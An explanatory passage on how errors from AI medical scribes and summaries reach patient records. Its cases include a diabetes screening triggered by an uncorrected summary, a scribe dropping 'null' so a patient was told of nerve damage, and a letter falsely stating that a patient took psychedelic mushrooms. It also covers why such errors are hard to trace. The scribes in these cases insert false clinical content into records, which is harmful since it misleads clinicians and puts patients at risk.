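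A reviewer can find an error and still fail to correct the record. Fortune (2025) reports that a person reviewing an AI summary was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient was later invited to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false summary. This resembles the hypothetical chain from the ankle transcript to a diabetes code, except that a person had already been correcting the error.

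Some errors are noticed only when patients read their records. Healthwatch collected 44 accounts from the public and heard of several errors that patients noticed after a health professional had missed them. One patient, who also worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told that it was a typo. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another case from the watchdog's warning, in which a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination". The patient was wrongly told that they had nerve damage.

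These accounts can't show how often clinicians miss errors, because people chose whether to contribute and patients rarely see the mistakes that a clinician corrects before signing. The accounts also don't show how many errors both clinicians and patients miss. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

The patient may also have trouble finding out where an error came from. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who had surgery for kidney stones. She later read in a letter from her urologist to her family doctor that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. The urologist apologized and corrected the letter, but could not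 determine exactly how the claim had got there. With the recording and the transcript, Green could have checked whether anyone had mentioned mushrooms and, if not, whether the recognizer or a later step had added them.
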